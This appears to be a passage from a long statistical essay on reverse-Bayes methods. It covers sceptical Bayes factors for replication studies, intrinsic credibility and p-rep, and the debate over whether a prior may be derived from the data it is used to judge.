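BF_SA = √((σ_o² + σ_r²)/(gσ_o² + σ_r²)) × exp(−½[θ̂_r²/(gσ_o² + σ_r²) − (θ̂_r − θ̂_o)²/(σ_o² + σ_r²)])

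The replication succeeds if BF_SA is no larger than γ, meaning that the new data favour the advocate over the sceptic at least as strongly as the original data favoured the sceptic's prior over no effect. The smallest γ for which this holds is the sceptical Bayes factor.

In an example from Pawel and Held, the original and replication studies are equally precise and have z-values of 3 and 2.5. At γ = 1/10, g is 1.6 and the replication favours the advocate by only 3.5 to 1, short of the required 10 to 1, so it fails. At γ = 1/3, the sceptic needs a narrower prior, with g = 0.4. That prior predicts the replication less well, so the replication favours the advocate by 7.4 to 1 and succeeds. The sceptical Bayes factor lies between these cut-offs, at about 1/5.

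For the worked pair it is only 1/2.4. The new estimate of 0.33 is a poor fit for the sceptic, who expected almost no effect, but it is not a very good fit for the advocate, who expected about 0.57.

### Where the methods disagree

Pawel and Held reanalysed the 21 pairs of original and replication studies in the Social Sciences Replication Project, which repeated experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*. The sceptical Bayes factor was below 1/3 for nine pairs, including three below 1/10, and between 1/3 and 1 for four more. It did not exist for the other eight, because the replication's estimate was too small, or in the wrong direction, for the advocate's position to pass the test at any cut-off.

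The table shows five of the closer cases, all of which pass the two-trials rule. It also includes the replication Bayes factor, which Josine Verhagen and Wagenmakers proposed in 2014 to compare the advocate's prior with exactly no effect.

| Original study | Relative sample size | Replication effect, as a fraction of the original | Golden sceptical p-value, rescaled | Sceptical Bayes factor | Replication Bayes factor |
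|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kovács and colleagues | 4.4 | 1.38 | 0.009 | 1/3.2 | below 1/1,000 |
| Nishi and colleagues | 2.4 | 0.57 | 0.016 | 1/2.5 | 1/8.2 |
| Janssen and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.003 | 1/1.6 | 1/1.6 |
| Balafoutas and Sutter | 3.5 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 1/1.6 | 1/3.9 |
| Pyc and Rawson | 9.2 | 0.38 | 0.061 | 1/1.2 | 1/4.0 |

Kovács and colleagues studied whether infants and adults are sensitive to other people's beliefs. A replication of their study gave overwhelming evidence for the effect, but the sceptical Bayes factor can never be smaller than the minimum Bayes factor of the original, which was 1/3.2. The replication Bayes factor is a better guide to whether the effect exists, because the sceptical Bayes factor also reflects how weak the original evidence was.

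The experiment by Janssen and colleagues, on how groups manage shared resources, produces the sharpest disagreement between the two reverse-Bayes measures. The original evidence was so strong that only a sceptic with a very narrow prior could doubt it, and almost any clearly positive result conflicts with such a prior. The sceptical p-value therefore hardly penalised the replication for finding an effect half as large. The sceptical Bayes factor did penalise it, because the advocate had predicted an effect twice the size of the one found. The Bayes factor is therefore more useful here for judging whether the original estimate was about right.

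The usual normal approximation can be inaccurate when studies are very small. The original experiment by Aviezer and colleagues had 15 participants, and the replication had 14. The approximation gave a sceptical Bayes factor of 1/78, whereas an exact calculation gave 1/15.

### Can a larger replication settle the contest?

Consonni and Egidi (2024), in *Assessing replication success via skeptical mixture priors*, show that even an infinitely large replication may not provide decisive evidence for either the sceptic or the advocate. As the replication grows, BF_SA approaches the height of the sceptic's prior at the true effect divided by the height of the advocate's. This ratio is fixed because both priors allow for every possible effect, and the data can only identify the true effect.

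How well a replication can separate the two priors depends on the original study and the true effect. For the worked pair with γ = 1/3, an infinitely large replication would favour the advocate by about 500 to 1 if it found an effect of 0.33, and the sceptic by about 900 to 1 if it found exactly zero. But if the original z-value was 2.5 and the true effect is half the original estimate, the two priors have almost the same density at the true effect, and no amount of new data will separate them.

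Pawel and Held reply that overwhelming evidence of successful replication has to come from both studies. If both grow together, the sceptical Bayes factor does approach zero, as long as the true effect in the replication is more than about 41% of the true effect in the original. Their reply is consistent with their definition of success, but replicators can't enlarge the original study, so the limit that Consonni and Egidi describe still applies to them.

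Consonni and Egidi also object that the sceptic's prior can be unrealistic given the original data. For the original study by Derex and colleagues, a prior-predictive check of that prior gives a p-value of 0.001. Consonni and Egidi propose a sceptic who puts some of her probability on exactly zero and spreads the rest more widely. The proportions are chosen so that she is still just unconvinced, but the check gives a p-value the analyst has set in advance. The evidence for this sceptic then grows without limit as the replication gets larger if the true effect is zero, but the evidence for the advocate still has a ceiling if it isn't.

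For the study by Derex and colleagues, setting the check at 0.01 produces a sceptical prior with 96% of its probability on exactly zero, and the measure of success improves from about 1/9 to 1/20. For a study by Gneezy and colleagues, the same setting weakens the measure from about 1/7 to 1/3. The ordinary sceptical prior for that study had a p-value of 0.034, so the 0.01 setting made the prior less realistic. A setting of 0.05 or 0.1 restores agreement with the ordinary method. The mixture can make an implausible sceptical prior more realistic, but the analyst has to choose a second number, and that choice can change a replication's result from moderate evidence to almost none.

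## What can be said when no outside evidence exists?

Testing a required prior usually takes evidence from outside the study, such as the record of similar treatments or a replication. Matthews calls findings without such evidence "out of the blue" and considers them most familiar in epidemiology, where exploratory studies often report unexpected links between an environmental factor and a disease. A reader can still work out how sceptical she must be to doubt such a finding, but she can compare that prior only with the finding itself.

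Matthews proposed checking whether a finding conflicts with the prior needed to make it unconvincing. If it does, the finding has intrinsic credibility. Otherwise, a sceptic could allow for effects as large as the one the study found and still be unconvinced. To persuade her, the researchers would need earlier evidence of even larger effects, which doesn't exist for an unprecedented finding.

### Two thresholds

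Matthews requires the estimate to lie outside the critical prior interval, so |θ̂| must exceed S. As in the derivation of the golden level, S = |θ̂|/√(K(K − 1)), where K = z²/z_crit². K(K − 1) must therefore be above 1, which requires K to be above the golden ratio, 1.618. At α = 0.05, this means |z| must be above 1.96 × √1.618, or 2.49, which corresponds to a p-value of at most 0.013.

Matthews's two invented trials with p = 0.001 pass this test, but two others fail it despite being significant. One has 100 patients, an odds ratio of 2.67 and p = 0.03, with a scepticism limit of 7.3. The other has 1,000 patients, an odds ratio of 1.41 and p = 0.025, with a limit of 1.69. In both cases, a doubter can accept that effects well above the estimate are plausible and still find the result unconvincing.

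Held objects that this comparison ignores the uncertainty of the estimate, and uses Box's prior-predictive check instead. If the sceptic's prior is right, the estimate varies around zero with variance (1 + g)σ², so the squared test statistic is z²/(1 + g). Because 1 + g equals K/(K − 1), this simplifies to

t² = z² − z_crit²

The estimate conflicts with the prior at level α if t² is at least z_crit², which requires

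z² ≥ 2 × z_crit²

At α = 0.05, |z| must be at least 2.77, and the p-value at most 0.0056.

This condition holds exactly when g is 1 or less. A finding therefore passes Held's test if a doubter has to reason as though she had already seen a study that found no effect and was at least as precise as this one. In the levamisole trial, g was almost exactly 1, so its result is at the boundary.

A reader can run the test from a published confidence interval. The limits are θ̂ ± z_crit × σ, and at the threshold θ̂ equals √2 × z_crit × σ, so the ratio of the limit further from zero to the nearer one is

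(√2 + 1)/(√2 − 1) = 3 + 2√2 ≈ 5.8

Held's credibility ratio divides the confidence limit farther from zero by the nearer one, and a finding passes if the ratio is below 5.8. The multiplier z_crit cancels, so the same threshold works for a 90% or a 99% interval, although the result then applies at that level. For odds ratios, the reader takes logarithms first. RECOVERY's limits of −0.82 and −0.25 give a ratio of 3.27, so it passes easily. Held illustrated the scepticism limit with two intervals of equal width. The interval from 1 to 4 has a ratio of 4 and passes, while the one from 1/3 to 10/3 has a ratio of 10 and fails. Matthews's test is more lenient, with a threshold of about 8.4.

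### A p-value for intrinsic credibility

To avoid choosing α in advance, Held looks for the smallest α at which a finding is intrinsically credible. Setting z² equal to 2 × z_crit² gives z_crit = |z|/√2, and the corresponding p-value is

p_IC = 2(1 − Φ(|z|/√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For RECOVERY p_IC is 0.01, and for REMAP-CAP it is 0.46.

This is the p-value that results from doubling the variance of the estimate. Held and colleagues note that Copas and Eguchi recommended the same doubling in 2005 as a simple allowance for uncertainty about the statistical model. This p-value is also the sceptical p-value the study would have if an equally large replication reproduced its result exactly. For an original p-value of 0.01, it is 0.069.

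### Would a replication point the same way?

Held gives p_IC a more direct meaning, as twice the probability that a second study with the same design would find an effect in the opposite direction. If all effect sizes were equally likely before the first study, the true effect afterwards has a normal distribution centred on the estimate θ̂ with variance σ². The second study's estimate has its own error, also of variance σ², so it has a normal distribution centred on θ̂ with variance 2σ². The probability that it falls on the other side of zero from θ̂ is therefore 1 − Φ(|z|/√2), or half of p_IC. The probability that an identical trial would again favour steroids is 99.5% for RECOVERY and 77% for REMAP-CAP.

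The psychologist Peter Killeen had proposed this probability in 2005, under the name p-rep, as a replacement for the p-value. According to Replication Index's *P-REP (2005-2009)* (2017), the editor of *Psychological Science* encouraged authors to report it from 2006 to 2009, and interest declined after statisticians criticised it and a new editor took over.

The calculation assumes that the replication has the same design, precision and true effect as the original. It gives no probability to an effect of exactly zero. Its most disputed assumption is the flat prior. Iverson, Lee and Wagenmakers, in *prep Misestimates the Probability of Replication*, point out that nobody thinks nature produces effects of 500, 50, 5 and 0.5 standard deviations equally often. A flat prior gives too little weight to effects near zero, so p-rep is too optimistic about small effects, where researchers most need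 help.

In one of their simulated experiments, with ten people in each group, the true effect was 0.28 standard deviations but the observed effect was 0.90. This gave a p-rep of 90%, but the true probability of a second result in the same direction was 73%. They ran a million such experiments for each of several sample sizes and research strategies, some aimed at small effects and others open to large ones. The typical error of p-rep ranged from 11 to 22 percentage points. A realistic prior removed the bias, but p-rep still varied widely from one experiment to the next. *A model-averaging approach to replication* (2010) also traces the overestimation to the flat prior.

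Killeen and a co-author defended the flat prior by arguing that it adds nothing from outside the experiment. Iverson and colleagues replied that anyone who knows what a standardised effect size is already knows that 0.3 is far more likely than 30. Lecoutre and Killeen later argued for a version that predicts the sign of the effect in a different but related experiment. *The random effects prep continues to mispredict the probability of replication* (2010) reports that their supporting results were incorrect.

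The size of the bias in medicine is easier to judge from the Cochrane trials. *How large should the next study be?* compares the flat prior with one estimated from about 46,000 z-values from these trials. The table adds p_IC for the same p-values.

| p-value | p_IC | Same direction, flat prior | Same direction, Cochrane prior | Significant in the same direction, Cochrane prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
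| 0.05 | 0.17 | 92% | 83% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0.069 | 97% | 90% | 44% |
| 0.005 | 0.047 | 98% | 92% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 0.020 | 99% | 96% | 64% |

Held's threshold is supposed to guarantee a 97.5% chance that an identical replication finds an effect in the same direction. With the Cochrane prior, the chance is about 92%, so a reversal is roughly three times as likely as p_IC implies. Even a result with p = 0.001 has less than a 97.5% chance under that prior. A sceptic whose prior has g = 1, the value at the threshold, would put the chance at 87%. The Cochrane figures may be too high for a finding that nothing had suggested beforehand, since people usually run trials of treatments they have some reason to believe in.

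The criticism of p-rep also gives reason to doubt that a finding can have no outside evidence. A reader who knows nothing about a particular chemical and disease still knows something about how large such effects tend to be and how often surprising ones hold up.

### The Bayes factor version

A tail probability is hard to compare with a Bayes factor cut-off. When the sceptic uses a Bayes factor, Held and colleagues therefore give her an optimistic opponent, with the same prior as the advocate in Pawel and Held's method for replications. The Bayes factor for the sceptic against the optimist, computed from the study's own estimate, is

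√(2/(1 + g)) × exp(−z²/(2(1 + g)))

The finding is intrinsically credible at the cut-off γ if the Bayes factor for the sceptic against the optimist is no larger than γ. At γ = 1/10, RECOVERY's sceptic has g = 0.59, and the data favour the optimist by 64 to 1. The Bayes factor is therefore 1/64, so the finding is intrinsically credible at this cut-off. The smallest cut-off at which it is intrinsically credible is 1/25.

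That number is not comparable to an ordinary Bayes factor of 1/25, because the optimist's prior is centred on the same result it is used to predict. In a replication, the new estimate may fall far from the old one, so the optimist's prediction can be wrong. The test is still demanding at strict cut-offs. A numerical solution shows that a finding needs a p-value of about 0.024 or less to pass at γ = 1/3, and about 0.0016 or less at γ = 1/10.

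### Does this add anything to the p-value?

All these measures depend only on the z-value, so they rank findings in the same order as the p-value does. Matthews writes that intrinsic credibility is more demanding for small studies because they need larger effects to achieve it, but the same is true of ordinary significance. His two trials that fail differ tenfold in size, and both fail because their p-values are above 0.013. Sample size has no separate effect because the sceptic's prior widens with the standard error, as a real person's opinion about steroids would not. At Held's threshold, the sceptic allows for odds ratios between 0.75 and 1.33 in a study as precise as RECOVERY, but between about one-sixth and six in one as small as COVID STEROID.

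Held offers some evidence that intrinsic credibility is nevertheless useful, concluding that it predicts replication better than significance does. The Open Science Collaboration's psychology project reported p-values for 99 pairs of original and replication studies. Held varied α from 0.0001 to 0.06 and counted how many replications were significant at the same level. Across these levels, 32% to 47% of replications were significant when the original was significant, and 43% to 75% were when the original was intrinsically credible.

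At α = 0.05, the intrinsically credible original studies are those with p-values below 0.0056, so an ordinary significance test at that level would have picked out the same studies. The data show that original studies with smaller p-values replicate more often, which supports a stricter threshold but not any particular argument for one.

p_IC does offer a different scale. A reader may think p = 0.05 is strong evidence, and the corresponding p_IC of 0.17 is a useful corrective. Unlike the false positive risk, p_IC doesn't require a prior probability that the effect is exactly zero, which should appeal to people who, like Senn, distrust assigning one. Its link to replication is less attractive because of the flat prior.

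The test can only protect against chance in a single, honestly reported result, although Held also describes it as a check that a significant effect is not spurious. Mrs Stewart's card guesses have a credibility ratio of about 1.2 and would pass by an enormous margin, whatever produced them. Selection is a more common danger. If an epidemiologist tests 100 unrelated exposures that have no effect, there is a 43% chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.0056. "Out of the blue" findings tend to come from exploratory studies, so a reader needs to know how many comparisons the researchers made.

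### Using the same data twice

Box's check normally tests a prior that somebody held before seeing the data. Here, the estimate first determines the sceptic's prior and then serves as the evidence against it. A larger estimate increases the conflict because it lies further from zero and also makes the sceptic's prior narrower.

Held acknowledges that checking data against a prior derived from them is unusual but, extending an argument by the statistician David Cox, sees "nothing intrinsically inconsistent" in it. Other statistical methods also derive priors from the data. This is a fair answer to the charge of contradiction, but it doesn't settle what the resulting probability means. For RECOVERY, the check against the required prior gives a p-value of about 0.002. If a sceptic had chosen g = 0.39 beforehand, this would be their chance of seeing a result so extreme, but that value was calculated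 from the trial's result.

A better defence of p_IC starts with a sceptic who decides before the study that her prior will be as precise as the study's estimate, so that g is 1. To set this prior, she needs to know only the study's precision, not its result. If her prior is right, the estimate has variance 2σ², and the ordinary prior-predictive check gives a p-value of 2(1 − Φ(|z|/√2)), which is p_IC. RECOVERY's value of 0.01 means that if she were right about the likely effects of steroids, one such trial in a hundred would produce an estimate at least that far from zero.

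Read this way, p_IC does not use the data twice. But the reader then needs a reason to set g to 1, and without outside evidence she has no good one. The defence doesn't extend to the Bayes factor version, where the optimist's prior depends on the estimate.

### An argument for p < 0.005?

In 2018 Daniel Benjamin and colleagues proposed lowering the significance threshold for new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005 and calling results between the two "suggestive". They based the proposal on Bayes factors and the rate of false discoveries. Held presents the 0.0056 threshold as a new argument for the same proposal, because results that are significant but not intrinsically credible fall almost exactly in the "suggestive" range.

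The match depends on using α = 0.05 twice, once to decide when the sceptic is unconvinced and again to decide when the estimate conflicts with her prior. The two levels need not be equal. If they differ, the condition is that z² is at least the sum of the two squared critical values, which gives the following thresholds.

| α for the sceptic's credible interval | α for the conflict with her prior | Highest p-value that passes |
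|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.011 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0056 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0012 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |

Held chose 0.05 by convention and gives 0.02 for readers who prefer 90% intervals. Held adds that nobody has to replace 95% intervals with 99.5% ones, because the check works at the interval's own level, and that readers who dislike thresholds can report p_IC. These replies are reasonable, but they imply that 0.0056 is only as well founded as the 0.05 it came from. Matthews's version gives 0.013 from the same α, so the closeness of 0.0056 to 0.005 looks partly like luck.

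The argument is stronger as a point about consistency. Someone who treats 0.05 as the standard for both steps should require stronger evidence than p < 0.05 before believing a claim with no other support, and every row of the table that starts from 0.05 supports this conclusion. Weaker results should not necessarily be discarded. Matthews insists that a finding that fails his test needs outside support before it is credible, and that such support may still emerge.

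## Is it legitimate to choose a prior after seeing the data?

Every reverse-Bayes analysis of a finished study derives a prior from that study's own data, and some statisticians object to this. Senn (2008), in *Comment on Article by Gelman*, wrote of using the data to construct a prior, "There is only one word for this and it is 'cheating'." Held and colleagues cite a 2004 textbook by Anthony O'Hagan and Jonathan Forster for the objection that an analyst could pick whatever prior gives her the posterior she wants.

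Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

1. A prior should contain only what the analyst knows apart from the study's data.
2. A reverse-Bayes analyst works out the prior from those data and from a conclusion she has picked.
3. The posterior that follows is simply the conclusion she picked, so it cannot support that conclusion.

Suppose someone wants to dismiss the benefit of steroids found in RECOVERY. She calculates that a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.09 would make the credible interval reach "no effect", claims that she held this prior all along, and publishes a Bayesian analysis in which the benefit is unproven. That prior carries as much information as a trial of more than 2,000 patients, so she has in effect invented data on that many patients. In a comment under Mayo's post *Can You change Your Bayesian prior?* (2015), Senn likewise argues that a prior works like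 extra data, and that no statistical procedure lets an analyst change her data.

### Does the prior have to come first?

Good argued that Bayes's theorem requires only that beliefs be consistent, not that they be formed in a particular order. Senn accepts the mathematical part of this argument. In a passage that Mayo quotes, he describes "downdating", which means showing a client the data, asking for her posterior and calculating her prior. He says this is as good an exercise in mathematics as calculating a posterior from a prior.

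But consistency is a weak requirement. The person who invented those patients has a prior, a likelihood and a posterior that are consistent with each other. If someone's beliefs are inconsistent, she has to change at least one of them, but the theorem doesn't determine which. Senn adds that if she may replace a probability once to become consistent, it is unclear why she may not do so whenever she likes.

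Good preferred people to imagine all the possible results beforehand and choose a prior they could accept whichever one occurred. He allowed them to change the prior after seeing real results only as a concession to the effort of thinking everything through. The charge of cheating applies to the modern use of the method on published trials, but not to Good's calculation about extra-sensory perception, which used imaginary data.

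Good's reply therefore shows that it does not matter when someone writes down a prior, because an opinion first written down today can rest entirely on evidence from before the trial. But the objection is about whether the prior is independent of the data, and the reply does not show that it is.

Held and colleagues also cite David Cox for the view that abuse is possible but not inevitable. In *Principles of Statistical Inference* (2006), Cox found nothing inherently inconsistent in people revising their priors after seeing data, but warned that "even initially very surprising effects can post hoc be made to seem plausible."

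A better reply is that the analyst doesn't have to adopt the required prior. Her result is the conditional statement that anyone whose zero-centred normal prior is no wider than 0.84 to 1.19 will find RECOVERY unconvincing. This is true whatever the analyst hopes to find. It doesn't matter that she chose the posterior, because she doesn't present it as a discovery.

Advocates of the method do not always keep to this distinction. According to Pawel and Held, Good thought that a plausible required prior would legitimise the posterior, and Held and colleagues say that analysts then use the required prior for further inference. That step needs a stronger justification, because there may be many plausible priors, and they can lead to different posteriors. If the required prior is plausible, it is reasonable to doubt the finding, but the finding may still be right.

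Matthews claims that the standard criticisms of priors "no longer arise" once an analyst deduces the prior from the data. This seems too strong. He relies on the sceptic being fair-minded to rule out absurdly narrow priors, but a sceptic counts as fair-minded if she gives some probability to an effect, and every normal prior does that. At a z-value of 10, the required prior gives 95% probability to effects smaller than 4% of the estimate, and a sceptic who holds it still counts as fair-minded. An analyst has to rule out such a prior by comparing it with outside evidence, so the argument about priors is now about that comparison.

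### Priors and the measurements they meet

Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, observe that in theory an analyst should choose a prior without reference to how the data will arise, but that most common methods for choosing priors break this rule. They think there is good reason to break it, because whether a prior is harmless depends on the measurement.

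The main example is a 2007 paper which reported that beautiful parents have more daughters. In a survey of about 3,000 people, the proportion of girls was 8 percentage points higher among the children of the most attractive parents, with a standard error of 3.3 points. A flat prior gives a 99.2% probability that such parents are more likely to have girls. But the proportion of girls varies little across populations, and known differences between groups are about half a point or less. With a normal prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of half a point, the estimated difference falls from 8 points to 0.2. The flat prior would have caused no problem in a survey precise enough to measure such small differences.

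The reverse calculation works well here. The critical prior interval runs from about −8.9 to 8.9 percentage points, so even a sceptic who allows for differences of 8 points can doubt the finding. Birth records suggest that a 1-point difference would be unusual. Those records existed before the survey, so its result could not have influenced them, even if the analyst looks them up afterwards.

Data can also show which features of a prior need attention. Gelman and colleagues imagine 75 trials that each succeed or fail. After 40 successes, a flat prior on the success rate and a flat prior on its log odds both give an estimate of about 53%. After 75 successes, the first gives 99% and the second gives no valid posterior, a difference few people would have worried about beforehand.

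This only partly defends reverse-Bayes. It justifies judging a prior's width against the study's precision, as the relative prior variance g does. But Gelman and colleagues deny that a prior should therefore depend on the measured data, whereas the prior that reverse-Bayes requires depends on the estimate as well as its standard error. Their test for a prior is "Could this prior generate the type of data we expect to see?", which depends on what we expect rather than on the result.

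Dynomight's blog post *good if make prior after data instead of before* goes further. The writer starts with even odds that aliens are visiting Earth and judges the grainy videos and odd pilot reports equally likely either way, so the odds stay even. That seems absurd, so the writer makes a new prior that divides the possibilities more finely. It gives 1% to aliens who let people film them only badly, and 9% to a world without aliens where people tend to imagine such things. Only these two possibilities fit the evidence, so the probability of aliens falls to 10%, even though the new prior also gives aliens 50% in total.

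The finer division is sensible, and hardly anyone would have thought of it before seeing the videos. But the answer now comes entirely from the ratio of 9 to 1, which the writer chose after finding the first answer absurd. A commenter objects that this counts the data twice, and recommends building the model on one part of the data and testing it on the rest. The writer denies endorsing double counting. Splitting the data is good advice for a large data set, but a reader who has only a published confidence interval cannot do this.

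### Judging a prior by what it implies

A reader who sees the required prior knows that calling it plausible will make the result unconvincing. A doctor who already prescribes steroids may find RECOVERY's sceptic absurdly pessimistic, while one who has resisted them may find the same sceptic realistic. Both can cite evidence, since the sceptic's range contained 63% of past treatment ratios in one collection of trials and about 35% in another. Dennis Lindley said he would change a prior if it led to an unacceptable posterior. Mayo, who quotes him, thinks this invites people to confirm what they already believe.

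"Plausible" is also an easy standard to meet. In *Plausibility vs. probability, prior distributions, and the garden of forking paths* (2016), Andrew Gelman notes that rolling 1, 4, 3 and 6 with a die is plausible but has a probability of only 1 in 1,296. He applies this to research on whether reading words associated with old age makes students walk more slowly. The effect might depend on whether the students like old people, or on their sex, politics or siblings. He reckons one could easily list 1,296 such interactions that each sound plausible, but they can't all be large.

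Advocacy priors are especially vulnerable to this problem. Matthews's advocate is 97.5% sure that an effect exists in the claimed direction. Someone who found that prior plausible for each of Gelman's 1,296 possibilities would expect about 1,264 of them to be real. She therefore has to judge a prior alongside the other hypotheses she would have found equally plausible, and Gelman argues that most of the effects in such a collection must be near zero.

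Another post on his blog, *ptolemaic inference* (2016), suggests a check. When the mechanism behind an effect is vague, the opposite effect is usually just as plausible. Before accepting an advocacy prior, a reader can ask whether she would have accepted the same prior with its sign reversed if the study had pointed the other way. If so, her outside knowledge doesn't favour either direction, and she has no reason to centre the prior away from zero. The check doesn't help with a sceptical prior, which is symmetric around zero and so doesn't change when its sign is reversed.

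The best protection is to state the outside evidence before looking at the result. An analyst can write down which earlier studies count as similar and what range of effects they support, and only then calculate the required prior. She can also describe the question and design to colleagues who have not seen the estimate and ask them for a range. Matthews's rule that users must give their outside evidence in numbers makes it harder for them to rely on a vague impression, though they can still choose convenient studies.

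These precautions are hard to apply to a famous finding, because everyone qualified to judge the prior already knows the result. Mayo quotes the statistician James Berger as saying that experts have usually seen the data before anyone asks for their priors. Experts could try to imagine not knowing the result, but Mayo calls this not very satisfactory and generally unrealistic (*The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson*, 2017).

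Senn also points out that if an analyst keeps her prior because the result looks acceptable, but would have replaced it otherwise, her posterior is too confident. Nobody knows how large the correction should be. The same is true of ordinary Bayesian analyses where the analyst chooses a prior late, but someone doing a reverse analysis at least publishes the prior, so other people can reject it.

### Choosing the family and the cut-off

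An analyst can also influence the verdict by choosing the cut-off, even if the data and outside evidence stay the same. The table shows the sceptical prior that would make the RECOVERY result unconvincing at each of five cut-offs. All the priors are normal and centred on zero.

| Cut-off for "unconvinced" | Middle 95% of the required prior (odds ratios) |
|---|---|
| Bayes factor of 1/3 | 0.88 to 1.14 |
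| 95% credible interval touches "no effect" | 0.84 to 1.19 |
| Bayes factor of 1/10 | 0.80 to 1.24 |
| Bayes factor of 1/30 | 0.73 to 1.38 |
| 99.5% credible interval touches "no effect" | 0.72 to 1.40 |

For the Bayes factors, the range describes the effects the sceptic expects if there is any effect, and the table omits the much wider second solutions. A defender of steroids could choose the first row and ridicule anyone who rules out a 13% reduction in the odds of death, while an opponent could seem open-minded by choosing the last row.

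Like Jeffreys, some statisticians think the cut-off should vary with the sample size. The discussant's slides *LRP Discussion of Leo Held OBAYES 2022* (2022) argue that interval thresholds must become stricter as samples grow if the method is to find the truth in the long run, and favour Bayes factors for this reason. But Gelman and colleagues warn that anyone who uses Bayes factors must be ready to defend every detail of the prior, even details that barely affect the posterior.

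A careful user can choose the cut-off before seeing the study's results, based on the consequences of a wrong decision, or report the required prior for a range of cut-offs. She can also report the required prior within several families, such as normal priors, heavy-tailed priors and the wider classes that Carlin and Sargent used.

Reporting several families of priors favours the sceptic, however. She needs only one plausible prior from any family to show that doubt is reasonable, so each extra family gives her another chance and never helps the finding's defender. Naming the families in advance limits the search, but no mathematical rule can settle which families should be included.

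### Taking the likelihood on trust

In all these calculations, the analyst questions the prior but accepts the model of the data. Gelman objected to this habit in his exchange with Mayo, arguing that people who worry about subjective priors should worry at least as much about the rest of the model. If a finding looks unbelievable, the study itself may be flawed, and a reverse-Bayes analysis that solves only for a prior on the effect cannot detect such a flaw.

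The survey of beautiful parents, for example, rated attractiveness on a five-point scale, and the published comparison set the top category against the other four. A regression using the whole scale gave a difference of 3.0 percentage points for a two-point gap in attractiveness, with a standard error of 2.7. That result is not significant, so no sceptical prior is needed to doubt it. Whether the survey yields a critical prior interval therefore depends on which comparison the researcher reports. Gelman and colleagues deliberately leave selection out of their analysis. Gelman and Loken (2014) explain in *The Statistical Crisis in Science* that researchers can have this problem without fishing for results, because the right analysis can seem obvious once they have seen the data.

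Confounding raises the same difficulty. *Is the positive association between middle-income and rich household wealth and adult sub-Saharan African women's overweight status modified by the level of education attainment?* applies Matthews's method to surveys from 22 countries. It calls a finding intrinsically credible if it provides sufficient evidence of an effect even without earlier studies. But a survey finding that meets this standard is sufficient evidence only of an association. Richer women may differ from poorer ones in age, diet or where they live, and more data won't reduce the bias from any difference the analysis fails to adjust for.

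An analyst can include bias in the model by treating the estimate as the sum of the true effect, a bias and chance error, where the bias is normally distributed around zero with variance ω². The variance of the estimate around the true effect is then σ² + ω² instead of σ², and the formulas for the required prior otherwise stay the same. If ω equals σ, the variance doubles, as Copas and Eguchi recommended.

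For RECOVERY, doubling the variance widens the critical prior interval from 0.84–1.19 to 0.63–1.58. The middle half of the required prior then runs from 0.85 to 1.17, almost exactly matching the middle half of the effects that Bartoš and colleagues found for heart disease. So a prior that looked far too narrow becomes fairly ordinary. This allowance for bias is probably too generous, because it implies that bias could easily change the odds ratio by a quarter, and RECOVERY assigned treatments at random. The same allowance might be too small for a study of household wealth and weight.

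The reader can also solve for how much bias would make a result unconvincing. With a flat prior for the effect, RECOVERY becomes unconvincing when the 95% range for the bias, on the odds ratio scale, widens to about 0.64 to 1.57. She can then ask whether a randomised trial that counts deaths could be that biased.

Selective reporting is harder to include, because the analyst has to guess how many comparisons the researchers made or would have made. Any model of bias also needs its own prior, which the study cannot test because its data provide information only about the sum of the effect and the bias. Surveying ten times as many women would measure that sum more precisely, but would not show how much of it was due to wealth.
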